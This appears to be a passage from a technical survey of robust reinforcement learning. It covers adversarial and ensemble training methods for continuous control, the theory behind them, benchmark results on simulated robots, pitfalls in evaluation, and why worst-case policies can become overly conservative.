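Robust value iteration visits every state and searches for the worst row of the transition kernel. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so an algorithm can't list its states or store its kernel as a table. Designers instead train neural networks on simulated runs, usually one for the policy and another, the critic, to estimate values.

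The minimum over kernels is then hard to estimate, because a simulator returns one random next state from whichever kernel the designer has set, and the lowest value in a few samples is a poor estimate of the lowest average. Suppose two identical simulators each lead to a state worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The lowest average is 5. But if we draw one sample from each, the lower value is 10 only a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2.5.

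Errors in the critic make the problem worse, because an adversary that minimizes the critic's estimates tends to choose states that the critic undervalues. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high in the optimizer's curse, and the next update then builds on that error.

Deep methods therefore approximate the minimum in various ways, so the environments they protect against often differ from the ones their descriptions suggest.

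### Learned adversaries

One approximation is to train a second network as the adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the method known as RARL in 2017, the adversary pushes a simulated robot with forces of limited size and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, simulate runs, and improve the agent with several ordinary policy-gradient updates.
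2. Hold the agent fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.

The experiments trained 50 policies for each of five tasks. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,854 on a two-legged walker, against 5,418 for ordinary training, and 3,590 on a one-legged hopper, against 3,614. RARL policies kept more of their reward than ordinarily trained ones when the robots' mass or friction changed.

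RARL's adversary sees the state but not the agent's current action, so its uncertainty set is s-rectangular and contains the transitions that limited forces can produce at the chosen points on the body. A change in mass can resemble such a force. Ignoring gravity, a body that is 20% heavier accelerates as if a force one sixth the size of the motor force opposed it. But the adversary pushed only the feet of the hopper and the walker, while the tests changed the mass of the torso. The good results on those tests come from generalization, which the worst-case objective doesn't guarantee.

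Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at every step. The best worst-case value then satisfies

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent still chooses the action with the highest $Q$. Its caution comes from $Q$ itself, which includes the chance that later actions go wrong, so the agent avoids places where one wrong action would be disastrous.

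For small problems, the exact algorithm finds the agent's best response to the current adversary, then switches the adversary to the most harmful action in each state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The deep version produced policies that were more robust to sudden pushes and changes in mass, and often did better even without disturbances.

The uncertainty set here contains mixtures of the nominal kernel, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the transitions that some other policy would cause. It therefore includes only transitions that the robot's own actions could cause, such as those following a wrong steering command, and excludes outside events such as a falling shelf. In a second version, the robot executes a weighted average of its own action and the other policy's action. This resembles a constant interfering force, and the best policy may have to randomize.

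M2TD3 (Tanabe et al., 2022) trains a policy against an adversary that sets the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction. The critic takes these parameters as an extra input, and gradient steps adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate and the parameters to lower it. On simulated robots, M2TD3 had better worst-case returns than several earlier methods. Its objective keeps the parameters fixed throughout a run, so it protects against the family of contexts the designer specified, without enlarging that family to a rectangular set. The gradient search can still miss the worst context, so M2TD3 tracks several candidates to reduce this risk.

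### Why alternating training can fail

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tested alternating updates on linear systems with quadratic costs, where theory gives the right answer. They used exact gradients, so sampling error played no part. One of their examples is

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07w_t^2,$$

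where the agent sets $u_t=-Kx_t$ and the adversary sets $w_t=-Lx_t$.

If training starts at $K=-4.6$ with no disturbance, the state shrinks by 37% per step. But a steady push of 1 moves the state to a distance of $0.15/0.37\approx0.41$ from zero, where the agent is penalized about 3.6 per step and the adversary only 2.07. The adversary can gain without limit by pushing harder, and its updates make the system unstable however small the step size.

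Starting at $K=-6.6$ avoids this, because even the most damaging push now adds only about 1.9 to the agent's cost per unit of energy. After 100 updates, the adversary settles at $L=-2.56$. Training then fails in a different way when the agent updates. The frozen adversary's penalty, about $13.6x_t^2$ per step, is subtracted from the agent's cost, so the agent benefits from keeping the state large. At $K=-3$, for example, the state shrinks by only 3% per step and the agent's net cost is $(1+9-13.6)x_t^2$, which is negative. Gradient updates therefore weaken the agent's steering until the system becomes unstable.

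The double-loop algorithm described earlier avoids both failures if training starts from a controller that can withstand every disturbance, such as $K=-6.6$. Zhang and colleagues first find such a controller by reducing the largest amplification, the H-infinity norm. When they started this step from $K=-4.6$, even one-step alternating updates then converged to the right answer.

These examples penalize the adversary for using energy and set no limit on its force. RARL limits the force and has no energy penalty, so its agent can't benefit from a frozen adversary in the same way. RARL can still fail if the limit is too high, because a strong enough adversary prevents the agent from ever succeeding. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, note that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller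 in systems that are hard to stabilize. The resulting policy may even be less robust.

Newer methods restrain the adversary. In *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the adversary maximizes the ratio of the agent's total cost to the total squared size of the disturbances. Stronger disturbances then help it only if they raise the cost by a larger percentage than the squared size. In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling every disturbance quadruples both the cost and the squared size, so stronger disturbances gain the adversary nothing. The ratio alone would also reward ever weaker disturbances, because a pendulum that starts off balance incurs some cost even without them. The implementation prevents this by adding 1 to the terms it divides by.

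At every force level tested on a simulated double pendulum, including one beyond the training range, the method had the lowest cost of those compared. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine mass combinations, although the masses were fixed during training. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum. Lee and Lee offer no worst-case guarantee, because the ratio applies only to the adversary that happened to be found in training.

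### Ensembles of simulators

A designer can also train a policy in several simulators with different physical parameters. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and coauthors introduced in 2016, draws parameters at random, simulates a run with each, and updates the policy using only the worst-scoring runs, such as the lowest tenth. On a simulated hopper, a policy trained this way worked across a range of torso masses, while policies trained at one mass failed at others.

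EPOpt selects bad runs, which can happen even in good environments. Suppose half the runs take place on a dry floor, where the robot fails 10% of the time, and half on a damp floor, where it fails 50% of the time. A sixth of the failures then happen on the dry floor. EPOpt therefore protects against a mixture of bad luck and bad environments, weighted by the designer's distribution over environments.

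In 2020, Mankowitz and coauthors instead took the minimum over simulators at every step. Their algorithm sends the same state and action to a few simulators and trains the critic on the lowest resulting value. The policies did better than non-robust ones in nine simulated control domains with altered physics. They protect against a larger set of environments than the listed simulators, because the adversary can switch simulators between steps, for example making a pole long in one state and short in the next.

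Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace these hard selections with gradual reweighting. Their method, RAPO, uses the fact that the worst average value in a KL ball of radius $\epsilon$ depends on a single unknown number $\eta$:

$$\min_{p:\,\text{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

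For the sharp turn, with outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 and a radius of 0.040, the best $\eta$ is about 0.077 and the result is 7.0, as before. The right-hand side can be estimated using samples from the nominal kernel alone. Any other $\eta$ gives a lower value, so a poor choice of $\eta$ makes the agent too cautious rather than overconfident.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator.
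2. For each recorded state and action, sample next states from the ensemble according to its current weights.
3. Use a small network to predict $\eta$, correct the prediction by bisection to keep within the KL budget, and calculate the robust target for the critic.
4. Update the policy and critic with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.
5. Score each simulator $k$ by the average value $h_k$ of the next states it produces, and set its weight proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is its original weight. A second KL budget determines $\beta$.

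Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated walker with its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values. They tested it by changing one property at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value. RAPO nearly matched PPO inside the training range and kept much higher returns outside it. Removing either the learned $\eta$ or the reweighting of simulators reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most.

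A harder test used a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m, but the test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, with disturbances up to twice as strong as in training.

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Error in the harder test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
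| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors cover only flights that didn't crash, which probably flatters the other methods. The evidence on crashes is weaker. Kim and Sreenath give the number of episodes as 20, and zero crashes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. (Rates of 12% and 16% aren't possible with 20 episodes, so the actual number is unclear.)

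RAPO defines its uncertainty set as a KL ball, but its simulators are deterministic, and a KL ball around a deterministic prediction contains only that prediction. The uncertainty therefore comes entirely from the ensemble of simulators. At each step, the adversary can shift probability among the next states they predict. A load twice as heavy as any in training is outside this set, so RAPO's success with that load also comes from generalization.

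### Regularizers in place of an adversary

For some uncertainty sets, the adversary's best response has a formula, and the designer can add it to the objective as a penalty. In 2021, Derman and coauthors worked out such penalties for MDPs. Suppose that in one state the adversary can change the rewards of all the actions by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\alpha$. Then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\alpha}\sum_a\pi(a)\left[r(a)+\delta(a)\right]=\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)-\alpha\|\pi\|_2.$$

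The penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. With $\alpha=1$ and two turns worth 8.0 and 7.5, always choosing the better turn guarantees 7.0, while choosing it 69% of the time guarantees 7.09. Changes to the kernel give a similar penalty that also grows with the size of the value function. But the corresponding uncertainty set includes kernels whose rows don't sum to 1, the fault that Kumar and colleagues later corrected.

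A more common regularizer is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which many deep algorithms already reward to encourage exploration. For one decision, an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$ also has an adversary behind it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\tau H(\pi)=\min_{\tilde r}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]+\tau\log\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau}\right\}.$$

The adversary incurs a penalty for replacing the rewards $r$ with $\tilde r$, and does the most damage by lowering the relative reward of the policy's most probable actions. An entropy bonus therefore protects directly against changed rewards. In 2022, Eysenbach and Levine extended the result to changed dynamics, but only as a lower bound on the worst-case return, using a transformed reward and a set of dynamics that depends on the policy. In one of their experiments, a simulated arm learned to push an object to a target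 and was then tested with an obstacle added. The policy trained with an entropy bonus often went around the obstacle, while the standard policy almost always hit it.

More recent regularizers often address a different problem, errors in what the agent observes. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study three of them. The adversary can alter each sensor reading by a small amount, but the environment's dynamics stay the same. They prove that the resulting loss of return is at most

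$$\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the average total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. This explains why a penalty on that distance helps. As a guarantee it is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 20,000 and no return exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if the distance averages less than 0.005. Andam and colleagues also adjust the weight of the penalty during training, raising it whenever the policy fails a robustness constraint.

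### Learning from a fixed dataset

If the agent can't practise in a simulator, an algorithm has to estimate the worst case from recorded transitions. RFQI, which Panaganti and coauthors introduced in 2022, does this for total variation sets. Let $\rho$ be the amount of probability that the adversary can move, and suppose the worst state has value 0. The worst average value is then

$$\max_{\eta}\left\{(1-\rho)\eta-\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[\max(\eta-V,0)\right]\right\}.$$

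For the sharp turn with $\rho=0.1$, the best $\eta$ is 10, which gives $9-2=7$ and matches the earlier L1 calculation. RFQI trains one network to output $\eta$ for each state and action, fits the critic to the resulting targets, and repeats. Its policies kept more of their return than non-robust policies did when the physics of simulated robots changed.

With this set, if the environment is deterministic, as in most standard robot simulations, the adversary sends the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ whatever the agent does, so the value of the next state is multiplied by $1-\rho$. An exact solution would be the same as that of an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$. Any benefit beyond that of a lower discount factor has to come from the way the networks generalize.

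RAMBO, which Rigter and coauthors introduced in the same year, learns a model of the dynamics from the data, then alternates between improving the policy on short simulated runs and altering the model to lower the policy's value while keeping it consistent with the data. RAMBO did better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, which test the policy in the same environment that produced the data. Its uncertainty set contains models that fit the dataset, so it protects against gaps in the data but not against a different environment.

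The October 2026 library by Chen and colleagues includes several successors. ROMB trains against adverse transitions from an ensemble of learned models, and PLR-PVL searches an ensemble of generative models for bad but plausible futures. FWM trains the critic on several generated steps at a time, without an adversary. In Chen and colleagues' tests, methods did not reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed for.

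### Adding robustness after training

All of these methods require the designer to choose the uncertainty set before training. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with an agent that has already learned a policy, a critic and an ensemble of dynamics models in the nominal environment. The networks don't change. Before every action, the agent plans as follows:

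1. Start from the trained policy's suggestions and simulate candidate sequences of actions in the learned model.
2. After each predicted step, move the predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers the critic's value most.
3. Cut a sequence short where the learned models disagree too much.
4. Use the results to improve the candidates, repeat a few times, and take the first action.

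With the method, return fell less when Herremans and colleagues changed a hopper's torso mass or friction, or a robot arm's damping or gear ratio. Most of the benefit on the hopper came from the adversarial changes to the predicted states, while planning alone helped on the arm. Without the check for disagreement between models, the arm did worse than with no planning.

The method protects the agent against displacements of the next state within a fixed radius, whatever their physical cause. When the agent plans one step ahead, the calculation is a single robust Bellman update. With longer plans, it no longer corresponds to a robust Bellman update because the adversary minimizes the trained policy's nominal value, and Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for this case. They also tuned the radius by hand until robustness stopped improving, which is harder when nobody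 can test the real change in advance.

Planning can also take longer than the simulator's control interval. Each hopper decision, with 20 steps of lookahead, took at least 0.09 seconds, over ten times the interval of 0.008 seconds. Each arm decision, with five steps of lookahead, took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds, against an interval of 0.02 seconds.

### Theory for continuous states

When states are continuous, the estimates can diverge even when robustly evaluating a single policy. After each robust update, the designer has to fit the new values with a function of limited complexity, usually by minimizing the average squared error. The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest error, but the fit can increase it again, so repeating the two steps can lead to divergence even if the function is linear.

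Earlier theory avoided divergence by restricting the uncertainty set. One condition is that no kernel in the set gives any transition more than $1/\gamma$ times its nominal probability. At $\gamma=0.99$, the probability of a stall could then rise only from a nominal 0.1 to about 0.101, so the policy would be trained against almost no increase in stalls.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for sets built from a finite list of kernels. In each state, the adversary chooses how to mix the kernels. The algorithm needs only samples from each kernel, and its memory use doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate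 even without an adversary. The guarantee for evaluating a policy holds up to the error of the approximating function.

One of their examples is a supply chain with low, normal and peak demand. The designer lists one kernel for each, and the adversary can choose a different mixture at each stock level. Mixing low and peak demand produces random switches between the two, not steady medium demand. The policy therefore has to withstand demand that jumps whenever stock is low, even if real demand changes only with the seasons.

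*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) also treats time as continuous. The environment is a differential equation with a known part and an uncertain part, whose parameters lie in a bounded set. The double-loop method nearly solves the adversary's problem before each policy update, as in the linear-quadratic case. The convergence proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the adversary's model can change only by a limited amount between updates. In tests on control problems with neural-network dynamics, robust algorithms designed for discrete time steps performed poorly, and their continuous-time versions did clearly better.

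## Measuring robustness to changed dynamics

Worst-case training of deep networks has weak theoretical guarantees or none, so the evidence for it is mostly experimental. Researchers usually freeze a trained policy, change the simulator's physics and measure the return. The outcome depends heavily on which changes they test and how they combine the results into a score.

### What the scores measure

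Most papers report some of these quantities:

- The nominal return is the policy's average return in the unchanged environment.
- The mean perturbed return is the average over a set of changed environments, usually with equal weights.
- The grid minimum is the lowest average return in any environment on a tested grid.
- A normalized score puts different tasks on one scale.

In the RobustRLlib library, Chen and colleagues normalize a mean return $\bar R$ as

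$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed reference returns for the task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they are the returns of a random policy (−20) and an expert one (3,234), so a score of 50 means a return of about 1,607.

A grid minimum is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return. If $\mathcal G$ is the tested grid and $\mathcal C$ the full set of environments, then

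$$\min_{c\in\mathcal G}V(\pi,c)\ \ge\ \min_{c\in\mathcal C}V(\pi,c),$$

because adding environments can lower a minimum but can't raise it. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 9, 8 and 7 with loads of 0, 5 and 10 kg, but a 7 kg load sways in time with the steering and tips the robot over, for a return of 0. A grid of the first three loads gives a minimum of 7. Finer grids help but soon become expensive. With three unknown parameters, 10 values of each make 1,000 environments, and halving the spacing makes nearly 7,000. A grid of fixed environments also leaves out dynamics that change during a run.

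The bound applies to exact returns, and noise can push a measured minimum below the true one. If 1,000 environments all have a true return of 100 and each estimate has a standard error of 10, the lowest estimate will be around 68. Re-estimating the return in the lowest-scoring environment from new episodes removes this bias.

The worst-case score also depends on whether the researcher averages returns across training runs before or after taking the minimum over loads. Suppose one run produces a policy that earns 10 with light loads and 0 with heavy ones, and another produces a policy that does the reverse. Each policy has a minimum return of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. If the researcher first averages the two policies' returns for each load, the minimum is 5, even though each policy earns 0 with one of the loads.

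### Choosing the changes

Whoever builds a test must choose which parameters vary and how far. In *RRLS*, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) vary up to three masses or friction coefficients at once. Some of their ranges are very wide, and one leg of the four-legged Ant robot can have up to 75 times its normal mass. Others are lopsided. The torso of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, can lose 98% of its mass but gain only 10%. Chen and colleagues mostly keep the physical properties of such robots between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal, so worst cases on the two benchmarks are not comparable. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses the same ranges as RRLS for several robots, which makes direct comparison easier.

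The change in dynamics can last a whole episode or vary from step to step. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) includes a cyclic schedule in which a parameter drifts up from one episode to the next and then returns to its lower limit. This imitates a part that wears out until somebody replaces it.

The changes can be random, or an adversary can choose them. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model as an adversary. The model receives the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to see. On Ant, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise did.

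Finally, the changes can be present during training or appear only in the test. Gu and colleagues found that PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell faster as noise increased if the agent had not trained with noise. A test measures how well a policy performs under unfamiliar conditions only if the disturbance is new; if the agent trained with the same disturbance, the test measures whether it can learn under that disturbance.

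### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | What can change | Robust methods tested | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite (2020) | 8 | Physics, delays, sensor faults, noise | 0 | Return at the end of training |
| RRLS (2024) | 6 | Masses and friction, or outside forces | 4 | Mean and minimum over a grid |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | Over 60 | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | 4 | Usually return in the original environment |
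| RobustRLlib (2026) | 14 | The same, plus delays and camera images | 17 | Mean normalized score |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the Real-World RL suite to test how practical difficulties affect standard algorithms. They found that mild versions of the difficulties lowered performance sharply when combined, though each hardly mattered alone. One of these algorithms, D4PG, scored 983 on a walking task without difficulties, 514 with the easy combination and 75 with the medium one. On a humanoid, its score fell from 934 to 103 and then to about 1. The agents trained under these conditions, so the low scores show a failure to learn. The combinations also included delays and faulty sensors, so the scores don't isolate the effect of changed physics. In another test, where only the physics changed after training, many policies failed completely.

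Robust-Gymnasium has the most tasks, but its published comparisons cover only a few of them. Gu and colleagues tested three robust methods on door-opening and lifting tasks in which two features of the scene changed together, such as an object's position and colour. RSC, which is designed to handle such misleading correlations, was the most stable. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but still new and not widely used.

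### Domain randomization against worst-case training

RRLS gives the clearest comparison of the average-case and worst-case objectives, because it reports both scores on the same grid. Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods on five robots, with ten random seeds each. TD3 is a standard algorithm trained only in the nominal environment. NR-MDP is the version of Tessler and colleagues' method that mixes the agent's action with an adversary's. The normalized scores are scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on each robot. The last two columns give raw returns on Ant.

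| Method | Mean score | Worst-case score | Ant, mean | Ant, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 2,600 | −124 |
| Domain randomization | **1.68** | 0.52 | **7,501** | 20 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 5,577 | **2,323** |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 | 4,651 | 960 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 | 4,198 | −745 |

Domain randomization and M2TD3 each did best on the score it optimizes. On Ant, switching from domain randomization to M2TD3 lowers the mean return by about a quarter but raises the minimum from almost zero to 2,323. This is the same kind of choice as the one between Fast and Careful in the warehouse.

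The other two adversarial methods, RARL and NR-MDP, did much worse. Domain randomization had a higher mean than RARL on all five robots and a higher minimum on three. RARL and NR-MDP trained against forces and altered actions, whereas the test grid changed masses and friction. Domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on exactly the parameter ranges in the test. The results therefore show that training on the environments covered by the test helps a great deal, but they provide little evidence about performance outside those ranges.

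### RobustRLlib's results

Chen and colleagues tested 273 perturbation configurations. The main comparison uses 220 of them to compare 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, with five seeds per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. Almost all of these configurations change a single physical property, at one of four levels of severity. In Hopper, for example, the mildest level multiplies gravity by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe multiplies it by 0.6 or 1.4.

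Robust methods had higher average scores at every severity level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell markedly. The size of the lead is hard to interpret because the groups are not well matched. Six of the 14 robust algorithms learn online, by interacting with a simulator, but only two of the six standard ones do. The remaining algorithms in both groups learn offline from fixed datasets, on a partly different set of tasks.

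Comparing each robust method with the standard algorithm it builds on is more informative. The table shows both comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Online, alters the simulator | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Online, alters the learning method | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
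| Offline, alters the learning method | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, uses a generative model | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |
| Offline, alters the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |

The generative methods have the largest gain over the standard group, but most of it comes from their base algorithm, IQL, which already performs well on its own. Each gain in the middle column is based on only one to three methods, and the intervals reflect variation between seeds, not between methods.

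The table also shows that a method's stated purpose is a poor predictor of its gains. The online methods that alter the simulator, such as domain randomization, target changed dynamics. The three that alter the learning method target false observations or misleading correlations, yet they gained almost as much in tests that mostly changed the dynamics. Some of that gain may come from extra training, because two of the three, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it.

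A separate set of 44 configurations on Hopper tested one kind of change at a time. Among the online methods, domain randomization did best with changed dynamics, as intended, and also with delays. ATLA-SA did best with false observations, its stated target, and also with altered actions, which it doesn't target. Among the offline methods, the best one depended on the kind of change.

Domain randomization's result is more impressive here than in RRLS. On Hopper, training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, while the main test extended to 0.6 and 1.4 but still varied the same three properties.

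When several kinds of change occurred together, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their nominal scores. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most, partly because of the ranges over which each factor was varied. In the arm-pushing task, the masses of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal, while the goal moved by only 0.25 m.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly steep decline for a non-robust Hopper policy trained on two fixed datasets, one from the target environment and one from a modified robot. The policy lost 41% of its score under a medium change in the robot's movement and 72% under a hard one. The losses were larger when training used only a tenth of the data from the target environment.

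### A humanoid, a drawer and a battery

Chen and colleagues also tested more realistic robots in simulation. The tasks included walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid and opening a drawer with a Franka arm. They compared PPO, PPO with domain randomization, ATLA and two "robust safe" methods, RAMU and SPiDR, which are also designed to keep a safety cost within a limit.

On the drawer task, domain randomization matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6% under conditions outside the training ranges. But none of its episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84% of SPiDR's. SPiDR also trains on randomized physics but adds a penalty for the safety cost, which plain domain randomization ignores, so the result doesn't show that randomization itself makes policies unsafe.

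When actions reached the humanoid 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns under changed conditions stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR combined performance with safety best overall. These comparisons use only three training seeds.

The last task was to insert a battery into a computer mouse. A large model controlled the robot's two arms using camera images. At the most severe levels tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. The score measures how closely the joints follow a recorded demonstration, so it doesn't directly measure how often the robot would insert the battery.

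### Common faults in testing

**Matching training and test ranges.** Testing on the training ranges is a fair way to check whether an algorithm optimizes its objective, but it is weak evidence about a real robot whose parameters may lie outside those ranges. This limit applies to the RRLS results for domain randomization and M2TD3, which were trained on the ranges used for testing. TD3 was not trained on most of the test environments.

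A policy can look robust because the adversary it is tested against is weak or attacks in only one way. In RRLS, NR-MDP scored about 10,990 on HalfCheetah against the adversary it had trained with, but Zouitine and colleagues measured a mean of 1,389 and a minimum of −819 for it on the grid of masses and friction.

*UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) use a better test, in which a new adversary trains against the frozen policy. The 2026 paper gives no adversarial result for SAC, a standard algorithm, on the grounds that SAC has no adversary of its own. But a new adversary can train against any frozen policy, including one trained with SAC. Without that result for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the robust training helped.

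A new adversary can also fail because its own training went badly. When testing attacks on observations, Andam and colleagues also searched over the adversaries' settings. For one type of adversary, they used a grid of 200 combinations and trained each adversary for 2 million steps.

Ten seeds can be too few to compare two methods' minimum returns. On RRLS's humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's minimum return was about 7,300 points higher than TD3's. The standard deviations across seeds were 24,000 and 17,000, so with ten seeds the standard error of the difference is about 9,300. Each method would need around 65 seeds for a difference of this size to be twice its standard error.

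Normalization can then magnify the noise. Because M2TD3 and TD3 have such similar scores on this task, dividing by their difference gives NR-MDP a score of −2.22. Including this task lowers NR-MDP's average worst-case score from about −0.18 to −0.58.

Trying many settings and reporting the best score on the test perturbations overstates performance, an effect called the optimizer's curse. With 20 equally good settings and a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, which is about the size of the gains from RobustRLlib's online methods. Choosing among saved versions of a policy by their test results has the same effect.

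An average can hide failures. Domain randomization's mean on Ant was 7,501, but its minimum was 20. *UACER* calls the average return over all tested parameter values its robustness metric during training, but this is an average-case score. RobustRLlib's main results are also averages, although Chen and colleagues define robust MDPs by the worst case. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each group of users, robots or tasks, and using CVaR to examine the worst outcomes.

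Changing one property at a time can also hide failures. With three properties and nine values of each from 0.6 to 1.4, a full grid has 729 environments. Varying one property at a time covers 25 of them and never tests combinations such as strong gravity with weak motors.

### A better protocol

A researcher can avoid most of these faults by separating training, tuning and testing, and then searching actively for failures:

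1. **Fix the ranges in advance.** For example, train with gravity and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, tune at 0.8 and 1.2, and test from 0.6 to 1.4. Keep at least one kind of change, such as friction, out of both training and tuning.
2. **Give every method the same chance.** Use equal budgets for training and tuning, and one rule for choosing the final version of each policy. Include the unmodified base algorithm and domain randomization over the same training ranges.
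3. **Test combinations.** Run a grid that changes several properties together, then search between its points for lower returns. Repeat the worst cases with new episodes before reporting them.
4. **Train new adversaries against every frozen policy**, including the standard ones. Try several kinds of adversary and several settings, and report the strongest. If none of them can harm an ordinary policy, the adversaries are probably too weak.
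5. **Report the spread.** Give the nominal return, the mean and the minimum for each task, calculating the minimum for each seed before averaging. Show how the return falls as the change grows, and report safety limits separately. Run a few seeds first to estimate how many the comparison needs.
6. **Find out what was achievable.** Train a separate policy in each environment where returns were very low. If that policy also earns little, as it might on an Ant with a leg 75 times too heavy, the low return says more about the environment than about the policy under test.

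## Why worst-case policies can be too cautious

In the warehouse, the worst-case objective selects Timid, which gives up 9 points on a dry floor and 4 on a damp one to gain 1 on ice. Researchers call such policies too conservative. They don't object to every cost of caution, because all protection costs something. A policy is too conservative if it gives up much of its return in likely environments to guard against environments that are implausible or that no policy can handle. This can happen for four reasons:

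- The uncertainty set is too large. In the earlier example with three final states, an L1 ball with 80% coverage guaranteed a return of 0.025, although the designer's beliefs supported a guarantee of about 0.15.
- The adversary can choose the worst probabilities in every state at once, even if the errors in different states are unrelated.
- The adversary can choose again at every step, so the agent gains nothing by learning. In the two-kernel example, this lowered the best guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37.
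- Every policy does badly in one environment, so the worst case barely distinguishes policies that perform very differently elsewhere.

Tighter sets built from data help when the radius is too large. The other problems require a different adversary or a different objective.

### Twenty bad steps in a row

Suppose the robot takes 20 steps and slips with probability 0.05 on each. It never slips with probability $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. The designer thinks the slip probability at any step could be as high as 0.10. A rectangular set lets the adversary raise all 20 probabilities to 0.10, which lowers the chance of no slip to $0.90^{20}\approx 0.12$. If the adversary may raise only two, the chance is $0.95^{18}\times 0.90^2\approx 0.32$.

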